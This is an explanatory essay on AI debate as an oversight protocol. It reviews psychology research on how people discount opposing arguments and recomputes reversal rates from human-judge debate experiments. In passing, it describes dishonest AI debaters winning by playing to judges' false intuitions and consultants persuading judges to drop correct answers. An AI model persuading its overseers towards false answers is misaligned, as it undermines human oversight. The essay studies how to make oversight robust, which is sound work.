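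A judge may, however, lean towards "secure" because they assume that no outsider can create directories on the machine. The same assumption makes "/safedir-old" a weak objection, so this judge can fairly give it little weight. In Benoît and Dubra's explanation of the false-alarm result, one belief likewise shapes both the first impression and the response to new evidence. In this example, though, the belief can weaken the objection but not turn it into support for "secure".

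Discounting is harder to tell apart from fair weighing in any experiment where people form their own first impressions. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to say what they expected a study to find before they read the report. Those whose expectations were confirmed rated the study's methods more highly. This suggests that even a lightly held expectation can affect a judgement of quality, but participants may have had reasons for their expectations that also bore on the methods.

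Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning people their first impression. *The Theory-Ladenness of Data* describes an experiment in which one group received evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded and another received evidence that they were warm-blooded. Each group reported a strong belief in its assigned theory. However, the groups then had different evidence, which they could legitimately use when they judged new data.

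A better way to assign a mere guess would be to use Hill's method and give each judge a computer hint that is right 60% of the time. The hint would contain no information about directories or file paths, and chance would decide which judges receive a misleading one. Judges who lean towards "secure" would then have the same background beliefs, on average, as those who lean towards "insecure". If judges weigh the arguments fairly, Bob's argument should shift both groups by the same amount in log-odds. If it shifts the "secure" group less, the defences based on background knowledge cannot explain the difference.

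### Four groups of judges

The full design records each judge's initial probability and then assigns the judge at random to read the congenial argument only, the opposing argument only, both, or neither. Separately, neutral readers, who have received no hint and have no leaning, give their own probabilities before and after reading. The average change in their log-odds is the measure of strength. For the worked example, the model predicts these final probabilities for the judge's first answer:

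| Arguments shown | Fair weighing (*a* = *b* = 1) | General caution (*a* = *b* = 0.5) | Discounting (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.5) | Discounting only beside a congenial argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Congenial only | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Opposing only | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

No single row distinguishes all four kinds of judge. Cautious judges and discounting judges respond identically to the opposing argument alone. Their responses to the congenial argument alone are needed to show that cautious judges give less weight to both sides. Judges who read both sides finish at 0.60 whether they always discount opposition or do so only when they also have a congenial argument. If the opposing argument backfires, as it may have in the forecasting experiments, judges who read both sides will finish above 0.80.

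The group that reads no arguments provides the baseline. Bardolph and Coulson, who ran all four conditions, found that opinions drifted towards the middle of the scale even on issues where students had read no arguments. Without that group, they might have attributed the drift to the opposing arguments. Their study has no independent measure of argument strength, because the students who rated the arguments were the same ones whose opinions were being measured. They also asked about policies, which have no agreed right answer. Published records of AI debates have a similar gap, because a judge's probabilities before and after a debate show how far the judge moved but not how far the arguments justified moving.

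Neutral readers are an imperfect standard because a persuasive but false argument can fool them too, and a judge who resists it will then look biased. It helps to use questions with known answers, so that researchers can also check whether the neutral readers' probabilities match how often they are right.

Rebuttal causes a further difficulty, because the model adds up the strengths of the arguments as if they were separate. In a debate, Bob's counterexample makes Alice's case weaker than it was alone. Some neutral readers therefore have to read the whole exchange in the same order as the judges, and their change in log-odds over the whole exchange replaces the sum of the two strengths.

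## How do people treat arguments against what they believe?

Psychologists have usually studied each step in weighing opposing arguments separately. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) describes three steps at which people can favour their own political side: choosing what to read, remembering it and evaluating it. Other experiments test a fourth step, in which people use evidence they have already taken in. The best-known results concern opinions that people already held and often cared about, such as views on the death penalty. A judge who glances at a path-checking function has only a fresh guess, so it matters which results depend on a belief that people care about.

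### Choosing what to read

In a typical experiment on which arguments people choose to read, participants state an opinion or make a decision, then pick articles from a list of titles. Half the titles support that opinion or decision and half contradict it. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined 91 such studies with just under 8,000 participants in total. They call a preference for the supporting articles "congeniality bias", a term from earlier work.

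The average bias toward supporting information was 0.36 standard deviations. For studies in which people chose between two items, Hart and colleagues calculated the bias by dividing the logarithm of the odds of choosing the supporting item by 1.81. A bias of 0.36 therefore corresponds to odds of about 1.9 to 1, so people would choose the supporting item about 66% of the time. Albarracín similarly told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

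The bias was stronger when the issue touched on people's values or they felt committed to their view. It reversed when the opposing information served a current goal. For example, people preparing for a debate want to know what the other side will argue. This is mildly encouraging, because a judge who is trying to reach the right verdict also has a use for the opposing case.

Studies of decisions people have just made give mixed results. In one experiment in the meta-analysis (Sears and Freedman, 1965), people decided whether to convict or acquit a defendant. Those who acquitted showed almost no preference between supporting and opposing information, while those who convicted preferred information that contradicted their verdict. But *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* describes an epidemic-response exercise in which 17 participants selected an average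 of 2.94 datasets that supported their own decisions and 1.82 that opposed them.

A two-sided protocol removes most of this choice by giving the judge both cases. The judge can still skim one, but how people respond to the opposing argument when they do read it matters more.

### Rating and refuting arguments

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the most famous experiment on evaluating evidence, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. From a survey of 151 Stanford students, they selected 24 firm supporters of capital punishment and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The students saw each study's result first, then its methods, some criticisms and a reply to the criticisms.

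On scales from −8 to 8, supporters favoured the study that found deterrence, by 3.1 points for how well it was conducted and 3.2 points for how convincing it was. Opponents favoured the other study, by 1.8 and 2.2 points respectively.

The students' reports of how their opinions had changed suggest that the opposing study stopped persuading them once they read its details and criticisms. After seeing only a study's result, both groups reported moving towards it, even when it contradicted their view. After reading the details and criticisms, they reported moving towards their own side, whichever study they had just read. The criticisms may have given them reasons to dismiss the study they disliked.

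Edwards and Smith objected that the supplied criticisms may have prompted students to argue back when they otherwise wouldn't have. They therefore used bare arguments with one premise and one conclusion. One argument was that executing a person ensures that he or she will never commit another crime, so the death penalty should remain.

In their first experiment, 54 students read 14 arguments, one on each side of seven issues. The researchers had recorded the students' opinions four to six weeks earlier, and told the students to judge only whether each conclusion followed from its premise. On five of the issues, students with clear opinions rated arguments against their view about half as strong as arguments for it. They also spent significantly longer reading the opposing arguments. When they later listed their thoughts about one conclusion on each issue, those who disagreed with a conclusion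 wrote more refutations of it than those who agreed.

Edwards and Smith explain this by proposing that reading an argument automatically brings a person's own beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with them, the person deliberately searches memory for material to undermine it, and whatever they find lowers their rating of the argument. People recalled more thoughts in response to opposing arguments than to congenial ones. If they simply had more facts stored in favour of their own side, the two numbers would have been about the same.

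In the second experiment, 85 students chosen for their similar factual knowledge of the death penalty received the same argument against it. Those who disagreed with the argument listed 5.21 thoughts on average, compared with 3.45 for those who agreed. Students with strong feelings rated the opposing argument especially low and wrote more refutations of it, though they often repeated the same point in different words.

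Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested how people choose and evaluate arguments in two experiments with 126 and 136 students. They asked the students to be even-handed so that the students could explain the issue to others. In the first task, each student could open eight of 16 arguments about gun control or affirmative action, seeing only the source of each, such as the National Rifle Association, before opening it. The most politically knowledgeable third of students took 70–75% of their arguments from groups on their own side.

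The students then rated four arguments for and four against a policy on the other issue. Again, knowledgeable students and those with strong attitudes gave higher ratings to arguments for their own side. On average, students spent only one or two seconds longer on opposing arguments, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068), but knowledgeable students and those with strong attitudes spent four to seven seconds longer, or 25–50%. In the second experiment, students also listed their thoughts about some of the arguments, and those about opposing arguments were almost entirely critical.

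None of this shows how much attention people pay to an argument's actual quality. Deans-Browne and Singmann tested this in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2026), using good and bad political arguments of the kind people meet on social media. They measured people's beliefs about eight claims, then asked them to rate arguments about those claims. They report that people's beliefs affected the ratings more than the arguments' actual quality did. FORRT, which keeps a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the effect, by a team that included Deans-Browne.

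People whose beliefs strongly affect how they rate arguments may still be able to tell good arguments from bad. In an earlier conference abstract, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), Deans-Browne and Singmann divided the ratings into "strong" and "weak" and found that people were better at separating good arguments from bad when they had stronger beliefs about the arguments. Another analysis of the data had not shown this, and the researchers concluded that it is unclear how best to measure the bias. A judge with firm views might therefore rate all opposing arguments too low but still rank them correctly.

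### Ignoring an argument and attacking it

People can discount an opposing argument by ignoring it, which means skipping it or barely thinking about it, or by attacking it, which means studying it for reasons to reject it. Both reduce *b*, the weight on the opposing argument. Someone who ignores an argument should spend little time on it and have little to say about it afterwards, while someone who attacks it should spend longer on it than on one that supports their view and produce a list of objections. Edwards and Smith's students, and the more committed of Taber and Lodge's, attacked the opposing arguments.

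Judges are supposed to look for flaws in arguments, but this causes bias when they examine only one side. A judge who searches hard for the flaw in Bob's objection but accepts Alice's case at face value may give Bob too little weight and Alice too much. As already discussed, it can be reasonable to examine a surprising claim more closely, but that doesn't excuse failing to check an argument that fits the judge's beliefs.

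The distinction matters for oversight because making Bob's case more prominent may help if the judge ignores it, but a longer version may only give the judge more to attack if the judge is already attacking it. In a debate, Alice supplies the objections, so the judge does not even have to find them. The students in the 1979 experiment seem to have used the criticisms they were given in this way, although both studies they read came with criticisms and replies.

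The forecasting experiments cannot show which habit was at work, because nobody recorded what the students read or thought.

### Do people move away from opposing evidence?

Lord and colleagues argued that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, which is a stronger claim than that people rate opposing studies harshly. After reading both studies, supporters of capital punishment said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to it, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable.

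Replications have supported the ratings much more strongly than this conclusion. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online. Supporters again found the study that favoured their side more convincing, by 4.10 points, and opponents did the same by 2.22 points. Both groups also reported that their opinions had hardened. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared opinions before and after reading has found that the two sides moved apart.

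Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, point out that researchers had also been counting two kinds of change as one. They regard a move from a moderate position to an extreme one as genuine polarization, whereas a move from neutral to moderate might only mean that someone has formed an opinion. Genuine polarization occurred infrequently after people read mixed evidence. The distinction applies to judges too, because a judge who starts undecided and ends with a mild preference may simply have learned something.

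Taber and Lodge did find polarization when they compared students' opinions before and after reading arguments. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action, final opinions were 27% more extreme than initial ones. Taber and Lodge used emotive arguments from real interest groups and a more reliable six-question scale, either of which might explain why they found an effect others had missed. Opinions hardened mainly among the students whose ratings were most biased, but Taber and Lodge did not assign students to be biased, so these students may have differed in other ways. Because every student saw arguments, they also could not tell how much opinions would have hardened if students had only thought about the issue.

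Guess and Coppock regard the lack of a comparison group as the main flaw in the 1979 design as well. In their own death-penalty experiment, they randomly assigned 686 people to read two studies supporting deterrence, two against it, one of each, or neither. They then estimated how far each study shifted beliefs about deterrence on a seven-point scale:

| Readers | Effect of each study finding deterrence | Effect of each study finding none |
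|---|---|---|
| Liberals | +0.30 | −0.18 |
| Moderates | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| Conservatives | +0.11 | −0.50 |

These estimates control for people's earlier opinions and other characteristics. Liberals were on average more sceptical of deterrence than conservatives at the start, yet every group moved in the direction of the evidence. The opposing study had the larger estimated effect on both liberals and conservatives. This may be partly because people near one end of a scale have little room to move further towards it. The effect of +0.11 for conservatives was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

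An experiment with videos about the minimum wage showed a similar pattern. Videos against a rise lowered Democrats' preferred wage by an estimated $1.38. Videos in favour raised Republicans' preferred wage by $0.80, although that estimate was close to zero before the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. A third experiment, on gun control, produced one apparent case of people moving away from the evidence, among those who considered the issue unimportant. It was only weakly significant, and it disappeared when Guess and Coppock corrected for the number of comparisons.

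Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, likewise found that people mostly move towards information that contradicts their beliefs and rarely away from it. This is good evidence that *b* is usually above zero, so adding an opposing argument will normally push a judge in the right direction. But it doesn't show that *b* equals *a*. Hill's participants, for example, moved towards the truth but gave contradictory hints too little weight. Guess and Coppock did not measure how far a fair reader should have moved, so their participants may also have moved too little.

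As in Bardolph and Coulson's experiment, people rated opposing evidence harshly but still shifted their views towards it. Researchers who only asked human judges which AI debater argued better could therefore overestimate how much discounting affects the judges' verdicts.

### When the belief is only a fresh guess

Most oversight questions do not involve anyone's politics or values. Few people, except perhaps the code's author, have an emotional stake in whether a function checks a file path correctly. Several results above suggest that judges without such a stake are less likely to attack the opposing side.

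Edwards and Smith found a significant effect on all but two issues, the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, which were the issues their students said they knew least about. Taber and Lodge's students showed little or no bias in most comparisons when their attitudes were weak, and those who also knew little about politics spent longer on the arguments they agreed with. Taber and Lodge think such people lack the motive and the knowledge to defend an opinion. *When Beliefs Yield* reports evidence that people resist persuasion partly to protect their identity, which a guess about computer code hardly threatens.

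However, people do not always need to be attached to a view to argue for it. *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason* (Michel and Peters, 2020) describes an experiment in which Hall and colleagues (2012) asked people how far they agreed with various moral principles, then secretly reversed some of their answers. Most participants (69%) missed at least one of the changes, and people tended to go on to defend views they had never expressed. They evidently argued for these positions because they believed they had already taken them.

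Experiments on simple perception go further, because nobody has any reason to care about the answer. In *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018) showed ten people a cloud of moving dots and asked whether it was drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. The participants then saw a second cloud, whose direction was independent of the first, and estimated the average direction of the two. The researchers modelled the answer as:

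estimate = *w*₁ × (first direction) + *w*₂ × (second direction) + random error

Participants were asked to average the two directions, so they should have weighted both equally, whatever they had said about the first. Instead, they gave the second cloud more weight than the first when it agreed with their choice, and less when it disagreed. A follow-up paper, *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (2021), defines confirmation bias in this task as the difference between the two values of *w*₂, which is close to the difference between *a* and *b*.

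Talluri and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from a task with numbers. The 21 participants had judged whether eight numbers averaged above or below 50, then seen eight more and estimated the average of all sixteen. The model also fitted the dot data better when the second cloud was classified by whether it agreed with the participant's choice rather than with the first cloud's true direction. This suggests that the choice itself mattered, even when it was wrong. The samples are small, but the correct weight of each piece of evidence is known exactly, which is not true in studies of real arguments.

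People can show this bias without ignoring or attacking the evidence against their view. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (2025) examined brain activity to find out where contradictory evidence loses its influence. It found no sign that the brain recorded this evidence less precisely, but people made less use of it in their next judgement. If judges of AI systems do the same, a judge who can accurately repeat Bob's objection may still not give it full weight.

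People can similarly discount opinions they disagree with. Kappes and colleagues (2020), in *Confirmation Bias in the Utilization of Others' Opinion Strength*, found that people considered how strongly a partner held an opinion when the partner agreed with them, but largely ignored it when the partner disagreed. *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity* reports that, in a memory experiment, disagreement reduced people's confidence less than agreement increased it. Doubting a source does not by itself justify this asymmetry, as the example of the half-informed adviser showed, though a person may have good reason to trust their own memory over a stranger's.

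In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (2022), participants made an initial choice and could then decide what to look at. They spent more of their time sampling the option they had chosen, and were then more likely to stick with it even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw, which would favour protocols that put both cases in front of the judge. This is hard to reconcile with the moving-dots task, where the experimenter also controlled the display but the bias remained. The tasks differed in what people finally had to report, and neither involved reading an argument, so it is unclear which is the better guide to how judges treat arguments.

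Confidence seems to affect beliefs people care about differently from beliefs they have just formed. Hart and colleagues found that people who were confident in their views had a weaker preference for information that agreed with them, perhaps because they felt able to answer objections. In the 2022 sampling task, people who were more confident in their first choice looked more at the option they had chosen. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) similarly found that high confidence in a choice led people's brains to selectively process information consistent with it. These last two results are probably more relevant to a judge who has just made an initial guess, and they suggest that the judges who are most confident at the start need the closest monitoring.

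Judges may also become too confident after hearing both sides. Michel and Peters describe an experiment by Koizumi and colleagues (2015) in which people saw two overlapping striped patterns and said which had the higher contrast. People were about equally accurate whether the contrasts were, for example, 50% and 30% or 25% and 15%, because the ratio was the same, but they were more confident with the stronger pair. Michel and Peters conclude that people base their confidence mostly on the evidence for the answer they chose and tend to neglect the evidence against it. If the same holds for arguments, a judge could be more confident after hearing two impressive arguments than two weak ones, even if both pairs are equally balanced.

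### Leanings that form while reading

Participants in the dot experiment had to declare a choice before they saw the rest of the evidence, but judges may form a leaning without being asked for one. J. Edward Russo and colleagues use the term predecisional distortion for the tendency to interpret new information in favour of whichever option a person currently prefers. The person has not yet decided, and may have preferred that option for only a few minutes.

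Carlson and Russo (2001) tested this with mock trials. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes how they gave 126 students background facts, opening arguments and witness statements from a civil case, and another 122 similar material about a different case. A second study used people called for jury service. Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) reports that both students and prospective jurors interpreted new evidence with a bias towards the side they already favoured. Carlson told HealthDay that a tentative preference based on information from the case itself was enough to cause this bias.

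Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, which concerns the effect of news coverage on jurors, gives another account of how an early leaning could do this. On this account, jurors build a story from what they learn first and interpret later evidence through it. They may ignore, undervalue or misunderstand evidence that doesn't fit. The leaning can therefore affect what they think evidence means, as well as how much weight they give it.

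Of all these participants, the mock jurors most resemble judges in an AI debate. They had no personal stake in the case, and they read evidence from two opposing sides in sequence. Their behaviour makes it more plausible that a judge who reads Alice's case first will discount Bob's counterexample. However, the jurors' leanings came from real evidence in the case, so some of the tilt in how they judged the evidence may have been reasonable.

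## Do debate judges change their minds when the opposing side is right?

Researchers need a verdict from before and after the debate to measure how often judges change their minds when the opposing side is right. The first experiments with human judges either did not record an initial verdict or used questions on which the judges had no initial opinion. In two later experiments that recorded every judge's first answer, debate judges dropped between a third and a half of their wrong answers and a much smaller share of their right ones.

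### Early experiments with hidden texts

The early experiments took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories. Researchers kept two answers to each question, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. Judges had little or no time to read the passage, so they relied on arguments from people or AI systems that had read it.

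In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid experienced writers to argue for each answer and pick supporting quotations. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story, which came either alone, with the quotations, or with the quotations and both arguments. About half the questions had a wrong answer that passed both of the researchers' plausibility tests. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments, so the arguments did not improve accuracy beyond the quotations.

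Parrish and colleagues have no record of which answer workers favored beforehand, because the software did not let workers choose one until the arguments had appeared. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them after finding them misleading. Ignoring both arguments is a different fault from discounting the opposing one.

The same group then added a round of rebuttal in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Sixteen judges who had done well in a pilot answered once after reading an argument for each side, and again after reading a counter-argument to each. They were right 72.8% of the time at first and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Without any arguments they were right 74.8% of the time on both occasions, and the differences were not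 significant. Although the judges answered twice, they had already read both sides before their first answer. Many of them could also have changed their minds in opposite directions, leaving the totals nearly equal.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* was the first study in which debate helped human judges. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. The only parts of the story the judges saw were short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

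These judges stated a probability before reading any argument and again after each round, so their records could show whether they discounted arguments against their initial leaning. But they rarely started with a leaning, because the stories were fictional and unfamiliar. In 91% of debates, the judge's first probability was between 45% and 55%. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test debate against strong existing views or confirmation bias.

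Judges could still form a leaning during the debate. The researchers looked for the causes of the wrong verdicts, about two dozen in all. In 29% of them, the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition of the judge's. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25%, the judge had stopped the debate after a single round. A judge who settles on one account early might make any of these mistakes. But the researchers classified only wrong verdicts, so it is unclear how often judges who behaved the same way were right.

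When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy (judges were right 78% and 80% of the time). Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where they used a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, and selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Their human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

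The rise from 60% to 88% means debate must have turned many wrong answers into right ones. But both figures are averages, so debate could also have turned right answers into wrong ones, as long as it did so less often. Khan and colleagues also found that letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy, and that judges were right 94% of the time when their final confidence was at least 75%. These results concern judges' final answers. They give good reason to think that people with no initial view can usually pick out the truth when debaters can quote evidence, but they don't show what happens when the judge already favours an answer.

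### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people did have opinions. They surveyed 650 Americans about it and selected 68 judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical ones. Each judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of argument followed, either from two copies of GPT-4o on opposite sides or from a single AI consultant assigned a side at random. Judges could ask questions between rounds, then gave a second verdict and confidence rating with a written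 reason. The AI systems could cite web pages from a prepared collection that included reliable sources and misinformation, so the side arguing for the wrong answer also had sources to cite.

There were 448 sessions of each protocol. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it slightly lower, at 60.0% compared with 61.4% before. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views:

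| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Sceptical judges improved under both protocols, and the 4.7-point gap between their final scores was not significant. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate evens out the performance of people with different beliefs. The result of their test of this was in the expected direction but inconclusive (p = 0.13).

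The two groups started with almost the same accuracy, so being a sceptic evidently did not determine how a person answered most of these claims. Someone who trusts masks may well reject the claim that cloth masks work less well, and a sceptic may accept it. The relevant first impression is therefore the judge's own initial verdict on the claim, and the opposing side is whoever argued against that verdict.

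The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker because the debate judges were more practised and perhaps more careful. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning best. This selection does not affect the change from first to second verdict within the debates, although less thoughtful people might have changed their minds at a different rate.

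### How often the judges reversed their verdicts

Accuracy before and after a debate gives only the net change. The paper's tables also give the number of sessions and the share in which the judge switched, which is enough to work out how many reversals went each way. The reversal rates below are calculated from those figures, and the paper does not report them directly.

Judges with mainstream views took part in 232 debates. Their first answer was right in 149 and wrong in 83. Their final answer was right in 165, a net gain of 16. They switched answers in 56 debates, so they must have gone from wrong to right in 36 and from right to wrong in 20. They therefore dropped 43% of their wrong first answers and 13% of their right ones. By the same arithmetic, sceptical judges dropped 38 of their 82 wrong first answers (46%) and 23 of their 134 right ones (17%).

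Judges in both groups were thus about three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. If they had switched without regard to the truth, about 74 of the 117 reversals across both groups would have been harmful, because most first answers were right. Instead, 43 were harmful and 74 were corrective. The sceptics were no more stubborn than the other judges. Still, when the opposing side was right, judges kept their wrong answer more often than not.

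The consultancy sessions make these rates easier to interpret because a random consultant sometimes agreed with the judge's first verdict and sometimes opposed it. Together, the consultancy sessions and debates provide three of the four groups needed to test for discounting, lacking only a group that hears no arguments.

| What the judge heard | Wrong first verdicts dropped | Right first verdicts dropped |
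|---|---|---|
| A consultant who agreed | 17 of 90 (19%) | 14 of 135 (10%) |
| A consultant who disagreed | 62 of 83 (75%) | 71 of 140 (51%) |
| Both sides, in a debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |

Judges changed their verdict in 133 of the 223 sessions (60%) in which a lone consultant disagreed with them. Rahman and colleagues wrote that disagreement in consultancy "frequently triggers resistance", having noticed that accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when the consultant opposed the judge. But the table suggests that accuracy fell because judges gave way too easily. They switched from a wrong answer to a correct one 62 times, and from a correct answer to a wrong one 71 times. Judges with mainstream views gave up 61% of their correct answers when the consultant was wrong, compared with 39% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official advice on vaccines are also warier of a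 confident AI, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

The last two rows compare judging with and without a second debater to defend the judge's first answer. With a defender, judges dropped 45% of their wrong answers instead of 75%, and 15% of their right ones instead of 51%. Removing the defender would be better only if an overseer could be sure that the opposing adviser was right, which is impossible in practice. A protocol that loses half of the judge's correct answers whenever the adviser is mistaken is a poor one. Some of the difference between the rows may be due to the practice and selection of the debate judges.

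### Would a fair judge have done the same?

After a debate, judges kept 55% of their wrong first answers. A fair judge would also have kept many of these, so they aren't all evidence of discounting. First answers were right 63% of the time, which gave judges some reason to trust them, and not every honest debater argues well.

A simple model shows how far this explanation can go. Suppose every judge gives their first answer a 63% chance of being right (log-odds of 0.54). Suppose also that the amount a debate should move a reader's log-odds towards the truth is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.92. The false side then makes the better case in some debates.

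A judge who weighs both sides fairly drops an answer when the debate favours the opposing one by more than 0.54. Debates favour the truth by that much 45% of the time and the falsehood 15% of the time, so this judge drops 45% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. Rahman and colleagues' judges showed the same rates, so these rates don't prove that the judges discounted the opposing argument.

They do not rule it out either. Suppose the debates were much more informative, with an average strength of 1.83 for the true side's case and 0.64 for the false side's. Suppose judges also counted the case against their answer at half its strength, and their final log-odds had a standard deviation of 2, partly because they sometimes misread the arguments. Judges would again drop 45% of their wrong answers and 15% of their right ones.

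The debates should have moved the two kinds of judge by different amounts. Readers with no leaning, whom the experiment did not include, would shift towards the truth by about 0.4 on average if the first account were correct, and by about 1.2 if the second were.

The judges' confidence ratings don't settle whether they discounted the opposing argument or weighed it fairly. Judges who began a debate with low confidence in a wrong answer dropped it 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those with moderate confidence and 33% for those with strong confidence. Discounting could produce this pattern, since other experiments have found that confident people process evidence more selectively. Fair weighing would also produce it, because it takes more evidence to overturn a firmer opinion.

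Knowing whether confident judges moved less in log-odds would help, but the ratings cannot safely be treated as probabilities. The researchers' low-confidence group consists of ratings up to 40 out of 100. Someone choosing between true and false would not pick an answer they thought was only 40% likely, so some judges must have used the scale to express how sure they felt rather than a probability.

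Another problem is that judges were not randomly assigned to their starting sides. The claims that mislead people at first may also be the ones where the false side is easiest to argue. Judges who started wrong would then have heard weaker arguments for the truth, on average, than judges who started right. Or the background belief that led to a wrong first answer, such as a belief about how masks filter air, may also have been a fair reason to doubt the opposing debater. In either case, judges who started wrong would change sides less often even if they treated the two arguments equally.

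### Judges who knew little about the subject

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people whose opinions were probably weaker. The researchers wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could carry over habits from earlier sessions, as the COVID-19 judges might have done.

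Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers called those who chose correctly "grounded" and the rest "erroneous", and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Participants then chose between two more specific statements. In the aircraft example, one was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it paid for exploratory research and lost interest when supersonic travel proved unworkable. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will naturally prefer the second. Across all the human experiments, people's specific answers matched their general belief about 67% of the time.

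After stating their confidence, the participants either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, then answered the specific question again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). It did not really change among the 80 people who had a consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence nevertheless rose by 16 points, compared with 10 for the people who read a debate.

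Carro and colleagues report reversals as a share of all the participants in each group. Converted into numbers of people, they are:

| Participants | Wrong first answers dropped after debate | Right first answers dropped after debate | Wrong first answers dropped after consultancy | Right first answers dropped after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 6 of 18 | 2 of 29 | 10 of 19 | 11 of 29 |
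| Erroneous | 13 of 36 | 2 of 9 | 6 of 20 | 7 of 12 |
| All | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultancy changed plenty of minds, but about equally in both directions. Debate changed fewer, and 19 of its 23 reversals were corrective.

The table also helps explain why debate appeared to help people with the wrong general belief more. Their accuracy rose by 24 points, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while that of grounded participants rose by nine, from 61.7% to 70.2%. The researchers note that people who start lower have more room to improve, and the counts support this. Twice as many erroneous as grounded participants began with a wrong specific answer, but the two groups dropped wrong answers at almost the same rate, 36% and 33%.

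That similarity has some bearing on discounting. Erroneous participants' wrong specific answers usually followed from their general belief about the subject, while grounded participants' wrong answers went against theirs. If people protect answers that fit their wider beliefs, the erroneous participants should have held on to their wrong answers more, but they did not. However, one or two people answering differently would change these percentages noticeably, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

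In a variation, 89 other people read a debate about one specific statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same subject. If the debate had corrected their general belief, they should have done well on the new question too. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. The uncertainty range, 49% to 67%, includes both no benefit and a substantial one.

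### Low starting accuracy and regression to the mean

The debate group's starting accuracy of 41.3% is suspiciously low, compared with 50% for a coin toss and an average of 48.5% for the human participants before they saw any arguments. A group that happens to start with an unusually poor score tends to do better the second time even if nothing useful has happened in between, an effect called regression to the mean. For example, people who were only guessing, and guessed wrong, have about an even chance of being right if they guess again.

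By a rough estimate, regression explains some of the gain but not most of it. A quarter of the debate group changed their answer. If they all did so by guessing afresh, roughly half of the group must have been guessing, since about half of fresh guesses repeat the old answer. Those guessers would have moved to the average of 48.5%, closing half of the seven-point gap between the group and that average. This would have added three or four points, but the actual gain was 16. Random switching would also have produced many more harmful reversals than the four that occurred.

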